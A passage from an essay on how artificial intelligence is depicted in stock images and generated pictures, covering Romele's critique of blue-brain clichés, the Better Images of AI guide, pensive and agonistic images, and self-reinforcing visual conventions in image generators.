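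In *What to Do with AI Images?*, Scotti (2024) tries to explain where the influence might come from. She worked on the same project, so her article isn't independent support. One of her examples is the picture on a European Parliament web page about the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. It shows two men in shirts facing each other in profile against a blue background with blurred code. The man on the left represents the AI. He has a transparent face made of glowing networks and holds out an open hand, which Scotti reads as a sign of helpfulness and loyalty.

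Scotti also searched a stock catalogue for AI-generated pictures of a "nurse". She discusses one result, a robot with breasts and a white coat, and only its neck, a tangle of dark wires, shows that it is a machine. The caption calls the robot "she" and describes her face as calm and reassuring. Scotti thinks the picture reflects a culture that has long put women in subordinate roles. She may be right, but most human nurses are women, and the picture could simply reflect that. A comparison with pictures of robot surgeons or engineers would be more informative.

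Scotti's broader argument is about what she calls the agency of images. She takes up the question Romele and Marta Severo asked in the title of a 2023 article, which was what the images of AI want. She distinguishes two senses of agency. In one, which comes from the anthropologist Alfred Gell, people attribute intentions to an object and treat it as the start of a chain of events. In the other, no intention is necessary, and an image has power because it carries the norms and power relations of the society that produced it. She also quotes the art historian David Freedberg, who pointed out that people kiss pictures, smash them, weep in front of them and travel long distances to see them. Scotti thinks all images have this power, including the photos on a phone.

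Freedberg's examples are good evidence that some pictures, such as those that people make pilgrimages to see, affect people strongly. But people barely look at stock images such as blue brains, and Romele and Rodighiero themselves repeat the common description of stock images as the "wallpaper" of consumer culture. Stock images may also influence people, perhaps because they go unnoticed, but that would be a different sort of influence from that of a weeping Madonna, and Freedberg's examples aren't evidence for it.

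If the pictures are symptoms, they are effects of the culture that produces them. Dissolving faces, for example, would reflect a culture that already sees people as data, and replacing the faces might do little to change that culture. The claim that the pictures numb people treats them as a cause instead. Romele can hold both views because he thinks of technology and its imaginary as a circle. But evidence that the pictures express a widespread attitude doesn't show that they also strengthen it. If the attitude came first, a survey could find a link between the two even if the pictures had no effect.

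Romele and Severo submitted a paper called *How Effective Are Depictions of AI?* to the journal *AI & Society*. They describe it in the subtitle as an experimental study in science communication.

A convincing test of Romele's claim about anaesthetics would be quite demanding, because the claim is about repetition. Researchers could give people a news feed for several weeks with the same articles on facial recognition and other disputed uses of AI, randomly assigning them to see the articles with glowing blue pictures, ordinary photographs or no pictures. Afterwards they could ask participants how much they worried about these uses, whether they thought their own opinion counted, and whether they wanted to join a discussion. If Romele is right, the group shown blue pictures should be the most resigned, and the difference should grow with time. Showing each person a single picture in a laboratory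 would test only a brief effect, such as whether blue makes people feel calm for a minute or two. The experiments with recoloured robots that Cave and Dihal cite have the same limitation, since they measured what people saw in a picture when asked about it.

The effect on policy is even harder to establish, because nobody can randomly assign governments to see blue pictures. The EU offers a rough check. Its institutions have used these images for years, even to illustrate their own rules, and according to Romele such images help maintain an atmosphere of trust in AI among officials. Yet in 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and restricts police use of facial recognition in public places. This doesn't refute him, since the law might have been stricter without that atmosphere. But it suggests that the pictures influence officials much less than lobbyists, lawyers and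 voters do. To find a real influence, researchers would probably have to follow one decision closely, such as a ministry's purchase of an AI system, and ask the people who made the decision what they expected the system to do and where they got that idea.

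## What images does he want instead, and what does generative AI change?

When a laboratory needs an image for a poster, Romele would like it to choose what Rancière calls a pensive image, one that provokes thought without steering it to one conclusion. For Rancière, such an image contains a thought that nobody can trace to its maker's intentions, and viewers feel its effect without being able to say exactly what it is about.

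One of his examples is Alexander Gardner's 1865 portrait of Lewis Payne, who was awaiting execution for his part in the conspiracy against Abraham Lincoln. Payne sits as if for a painting, and nobody can tell whether Gardner chose the pose or whether he meant to bring out the marks on the wall. Payne's clothes and posture could belong to someone alive today, but the texture of the photograph is plainly old. Viewers know he is about to die but can't read his feelings in his gaze.

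Rancière finds the picture pensive mainly because it combines different kinds of expression, here roughly painting and documentary record, without blending them into one. Viewers' lack of information about it is not the only reason. Romele likes this idea because it separates an image's value from its accuracy. Both faithful and fantastic pictures can be pensive. On this view, the usual stock images are a problem because each pushes viewers towards a single response, such as hope, fear or trust.

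### From the gallery to the stock catalogue

Romele gives two examples of pensive images of AI, both by artists. Fabien Zocco's *Black Box* consists of black robotic cubes that move slowly across the floor and seem to have a purpose that viewers can't work out. AI ethicists use "black box" as a metaphor for a system whose workings nobody can inspect, and Zocco makes the metaphor physical. The work doesn't explain machine learning, but in Romele's view it attracts and repels people at once, so it doesn't reduce AI to something to hope for or something to fear.

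Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler's *Anatomy of an AI System* is a huge diagram of the labour, data and natural resources behind the Amazon Echo, a smart speaker. Readers who study it closely can learn a lot about how the device came to exist. Looking at the whole diagram at once produces a kind of vertigo, which Romele compares to seeing an opened body with its organs laid out.

The diagram supports the case for accurate images more than Romele suggests. It is dizzying largely because the mines and workers are real, and an invented diagram of the same size would be much less troubling. This doesn't contradict him, since he says only that a pensive image need not be accurate. But it means that someone who cares mainly about accuracy could commission the same work.

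It is also hard to tell which images are pensive. The dissolving faces on Shutterstock, which Romele and Rodighiero found ambiguous, seem to have some of the openness Romele admires in Gardner's portrait. He could answer that the calming blue removes their ambiguity, but that depends on a claim about blue that he hasn't established.

Romele admits that art mostly reaches an elite, and he thinks the main challenge is to bring the pensiveness of these works into stock images. He is hopeful because agencies have changed their catalogues before. In 2016 Getty and the Women's Sport Trust launched a collection meant to challenge how pictures usually portray female athletes. Another agency, Citizen Stock, started in 2010 with pictures of "real people", such as grandparents and skateboarders.

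These precedents show that agencies can respond to criticism, but both initiatives aimed to make stock photography truer to life, which isn't Romele's main concern. Ambiguous images may be harder to sell, since editors often want a picture that signals "AI" at a glance. Getty may be willing to try, as Fredrickson, a creative specialist at the agency, has promoted pictures that use colour, form and space as metaphors for how technology interacts with people. However, this is promotional copy, and metaphorical pictures can steer viewers as firmly as pictures of robots do.

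### Better Images of AI

The main attempt to replace the clichés is Better Images of AI, a non-profit project that commissions artists and offers their pictures free under Creative Commons licences. Its library opened in December 2021. Dihal and Duarte's guide for people who choose or make pictures of AI, also called *Better Images of AI* (2023), drew on a year of roundtables and workshops with more than 100 people from technology, the media, education, policy and the arts. Dihal also co-wrote *The Whiteness of AI*.

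The guide advises against eight things: blue, descending code, human brains, science fiction references, white robots, white men in suits, machines that look human, and variations on *The Creation of Adam*. It recommends four principles:

- **Honesty:** show what the technology can do and nothing more, so a story about medical AI shouldn't have a humanoid robot with a stethoscope.
- **Humanity:** show the people who build, label data for and use AI, instead of showing AI as a person.
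- **Necessity:** ask whether the picture has to show AI at all, since a story about AI in farming could show a farm.
- **Specificity:** show the particular technology or effect that the story is about.

Dihal and Duarte want accuracy partly for political reasons. They argue that people who don't understand what AI is can't argue for how it should or shouldn't affect society. Pictures of sentient robots hide the humans responsible for a system, and pictures of androids with guns give people the wrong idea of what autonomous weapons look like. A researcher from Nigeria told one roundtable that when she tried to imagine a cover for a report on African women in AI, she could think of nothing beyond "brains and neurons and blue". This is only one person's experience, but it illustrates what Romele means by an imaginary, because the available pictures had limited what even a specialist could imagine.

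The guide also cites Romele for the statement that blue nudges people towards acceptance and resignation, and gives this as a reason to avoid the colour. Romele had offered it as a hypothesis.

According to the guide, misleading pictures also damage trust in AI systems. Scotti doubts that transparency would repair it. She thinks trust always involves incomplete knowledge, since people board planes, get vaccinated and undergo surgery without understanding how they work, so a list of facts can't restore it. She would rather build trust publicly, through visual education that takes people's feelings seriously. But people have reasons to trust surgeons, such as medical licensing and the courts. A picture can't provide such reasons, and if it makes people trust an AI system without them, it does what Romele accuses the blue pictures of doing.

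### Is a modest picture any better?

Romele's complaint that modest pictures discourage argument dates from 2022, before the guide appeared. He was responding to a wider movement, in which he included Better Images of AI, the Twitter account NotMyRobot! and his own ugly.ai.

Romele's main example is Getty's 2020 collection, where AI appears at most in a detail, as the divine does in Vermeer's painting of a woman with a water jug. He thinks viewers don't know how to categorize such pictures, and he finds it revealing that even Getty is selling stock images designed not to look like stock images.

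The complaint is partly fair. Whether an elderly woman should live with a smart speaker that listens to her is a good question, and a cheerful photograph of her using one makes it look settled. But the problem is the choice of scene more than the photograph's accuracy. An equally accurate photograph could show her family arguing about the speaker, or a worker labelling recordings from it.

The complaint seems to conflict with his idea of anaesthetics, but the two are compatible if the clichés numb people somewhat and the modest pictures numb them more. Perhaps the people who had learned to laugh at blue brains were mostly academics and designers, while everyone else stayed numb. Or the pictures may have prompted no debate by themselves, and campaigns such as ugly.ai taught people to laugh at them. In that case, a similar campaign could teach people to laugh at the picture of the elderly woman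 and her speaker. Romele has not given up the idea of anaesthetics, since he called a 2026 book chapter "Techno-Anaesthetics".

His own solution comes from early Christian quarrels over images. He says the two sides argued over the right balance between the visible and the invisible, which was supposed to distinguish an icon from an idol, and that neither side wanted to accept or reject every image at any cost. He wants pictures of AI to have a similar balance, because AI is partly visible and partly not. The comparison is attractive, but it won't much help a communications officer choose between two photographs.

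The officer might do better to look through the reformers' library, which is less modest than Romele's criticism suggests. One picture, by Fritzchens Fritz, is a photograph of a graphics chip, taken through a microscope, that looks like a city seen from a satellite. In another, by Jazmin Morris, a woman's braids form a structure like a neural network. Both combine things that don't quite merge, which is close to what Rancière means by pensiveness. Romele and the reformers seem to disagree more about theory than about which pictures to use.

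The more serious problem with the library is its size. In the Reuters Institute interview *What's wrong with the robots?*, the Oxford researcher Maggie Mustaklem says that none of the library's pictures suited a healthcare client she was working for. In *Can AI Visuals Move Away from Blue Brains and Cyborgs?* (2024), she had already called for commercial pictures that match particular industries and technologies. She compares putting a robot above a story about language models to putting a pear above a story about apples.

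Other efforts have followed. Wageningen University & Research's *How to depict artificial intelligence?* directs readers to the library and suggests searching for keywords unrelated to AI. AIhub's *Playbook released with guidance on creating images of AI* (2025) describes Archival Images of AI, a project that helps people make their own pictures from existing ones, especially from digital heritage collections.

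### Machines that picture themselves

All these reforms assume that a person makes or chooses the picture. With generative AI, a user can type "artificial intelligence" and get a new picture in seconds. Romele took up this change with Stéphane Degoutin, Antonio Somaini and Gwenola Wagon in BIAS, a project on stock image banks and algorithms in visual culture. In the programme of their travelling seminar, Sorbonne Alliance's *Séminaire BIAS* (2024), they argue that generated images carry the same visual conventions and social biases as stock images. One of the scheduled sessions was on the "cult of AI and its icons".

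The argument begins with training, in which developers give a model vast numbers of pictures paired with text and it learns which visual patterns go with which words. Scotti mentions LAION-5B, a collection of almost six billion captioned images that developers have used to train models. Stock images are an important part of the training data. According to Sorbonne Alliance's *Éthique des images de l’Intelligence Artificielle* (2024), the programme of a conference in Paris that October, Getty has made a commercial agreement with Nvidia, and Shutterstock has made one with OpenAI.

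When someone asks the trained model for a picture of AI, it draws on images people have already labelled that way, many of which show smooth white robots, blue backgrounds and floating digits. Some of the results then circulate. For example, the picture of a transparent-faced man on the European Parliament's page about the AI Act was an AI-generated image from Adobe Stock. Developers may later use such pictures to train new models, which can then produce more like them.

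The conference organisers concluded that the old imaginary could perpetuate itself and that AI companies would own both the symbolic and the material means of making AI succeed. They compared generative AI's advance on everything that people can depict to a hostile takeover bid. A session on happiness extended the argument beyond AI. Apps already adjust people's smiles to match the ideal of stock photography, and the adjusted photographs are then used to train the next models.

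The early steps of this argument are well supported, but the prediction that the loop will tighten is less certain. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025), which analysed 24,000 images on 160 topics from two image generators and Google's image search, contains a similar but conditional warning about stereotypes in general, that later models could become more biased if generated stereotypes contaminate the training data. Developers can filter their data, and users can ask for something else. The University of Turin's page on Romele's project compares making art with prompts to gardening, in which a person can direct what grows without fully taming it. Someone who wants a picture of a chip that looks like a city can now generate one instead of relying on an agency to stock it. But people in a hurry tend to accept the first result, so a model's default still matters a great deal.

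The point about ownership needs qualifying too. Getty and Shutterstock had great power over pictures of AI before image generators existed, and anyone with a suitable computer can run an open model such as Stable Diffusion. AI companies can also influence how people picture AI without using generated images. Kozanecka and Moloney (2024), in *3 artists reimagine AI imagery through speculative photography*, describe how Google commissioned three artists to create a collection of photographs called "Alternative Images of AI".

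### Why the clichés last

Vrabič Dežman (2025), in *Images of AI*, offers a more economic explanation for the clichés, which he calls the "deep blue sublime". He connects them with AI hype, which others have compared to a speculative bubble. In his view, the pictures help keep AI's promise attractive while hiding the labour, resources and money behind it. He doesn't think anyone has to plan this. He describes a kind of mindless inertia, in which editors want attention, agencies and search engines have close ties with media companies, and ranking algorithms favour what is already familiar.

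This explanation puts less weight on the single image than Romele's does. Vrabič Dežman warns against treating pictures as if they had power of their own, though he also rejects the view that only data centres and supply chains matter. He wants pictures that identify the companies and places behind AI, as well as pictures with new associations, so he doesn't choose between accuracy and pensiveness. He argues that neither kind will have much effect unless search engines and publishers change how they distribute images. That seems right, since even a brilliant picture won't change many expectations if it appears on the tenth page of search results.

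To illustrate the problem, he searched Google Images for "artificial intelligence" from Amsterdam on 14 January 2025, using an anonymised browser. The results were full of brains and blue and white humanoid robots. A request to ChatGPT 4o on the same day for an image of "Artificial Intelligence" produced a humanoid with a glowing, transparent brain among data streams and circuits. The Reuters Institute's interviewer also asked ChatGPT to show recent developments in AI and got a futuristic city of robots and blue screens.

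These examples show what the models produced by default, but they are few, and the models have changed since. A larger study, *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (2025), points the other way. It examined 818 images that six German print media had published with articles on AI in 2019, 2022 and 2023. Human figures, not robots, were the dominant subject, and the texts and pictures did not differ markedly in how they presented AI.

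The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because a search for just the words "artificial intelligence" returns the most generic pictures available, whereas a newspaper is usually illustrating a particular story with people in it. The German study is better evidence of what newspaper readers saw, but its sample ends in 2023, when image generators were only beginning to spread. It suggests that the clichés were never as universal in the press as their critics feared. That might not reassure Romele, who came to worry about pictures of people calmly using AI. The reformers would also object to some human figures, such as white men in suits.

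### Who belongs in the argument?

By the end of the Turin project, Romele and his colleagues were also calling the images they wanted "agonistic", according to the University of Turin's page. The term comes from the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who distinguishes agonism, a conflict between adversaries who accept each other as legitimate, from antagonism, a conflict between enemies. The team concluded that more transparent images would not be enough, and that the main solution was to encourage agonistic ones.

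Pensive and agonistic images are quite different, though the page mentions them almost as alternatives. Gardner's portrait makes people hesitate, but it doesn't give them anything to argue about, and a good argument needs people who take sides. A picture of a facial recognition camera that showed both the thief it had helped catch and the man wrongly accused because of it might start a dispute without being mysterious.

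Memes are another candidate, and they avoid the elitism of gallery art because anyone can make one. At the October 2024 conference, Fabrizio Defilippi and Romele were due to speak about AI memes as a practice of *détournement*, a French term for turning existing material against its original purpose. *Memes About AI as Sociotechnical Narratives*, a study of 560 memes from the website Imgflip, argues that memes can subvert dominant meanings but can also reinforce them through repetition. One of its four main categories is AI takeover, which suggests that people who joke about AI often use the same science fiction as the stock illustrators.

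An open argument also attracts people who don't argue in good faith. The Turin group asks whether deniers and conspiracy theorists belong in the debate or fall outside it because they turn agonism into antagonism. It leaves the question unanswered, and the two philosophers it favours suggest different answers. Mouffe offers a reason to exclude people who treat their opponents as enemies to destroy. Rancière uses the word "police" for deciding in advance whose speech counts, and many people whose grievances are now recognised as real once sounded like cranks.

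One reasonable answer is to judge people by how they argue instead of what they believe. Someone who thinks that AI is a fraud, or that it will kill everyone, can still listen to opponents and answer them, but someone who calls every opponent a paid agent can't take part in an agonistic debate, however moderate their opinion of AI. This rule still doesn't deal with people who argue politely from invented facts. In a dispute over facial recognition, it matters how often the cameras misidentify people, and a picture that misleads everyone about this would be a poor way to start. Romele can put accuracy second when he judges a picture of a blue brain, which deceives hardly anyone, but he will need more accuracy from pictures that start the arguments he hopes for.
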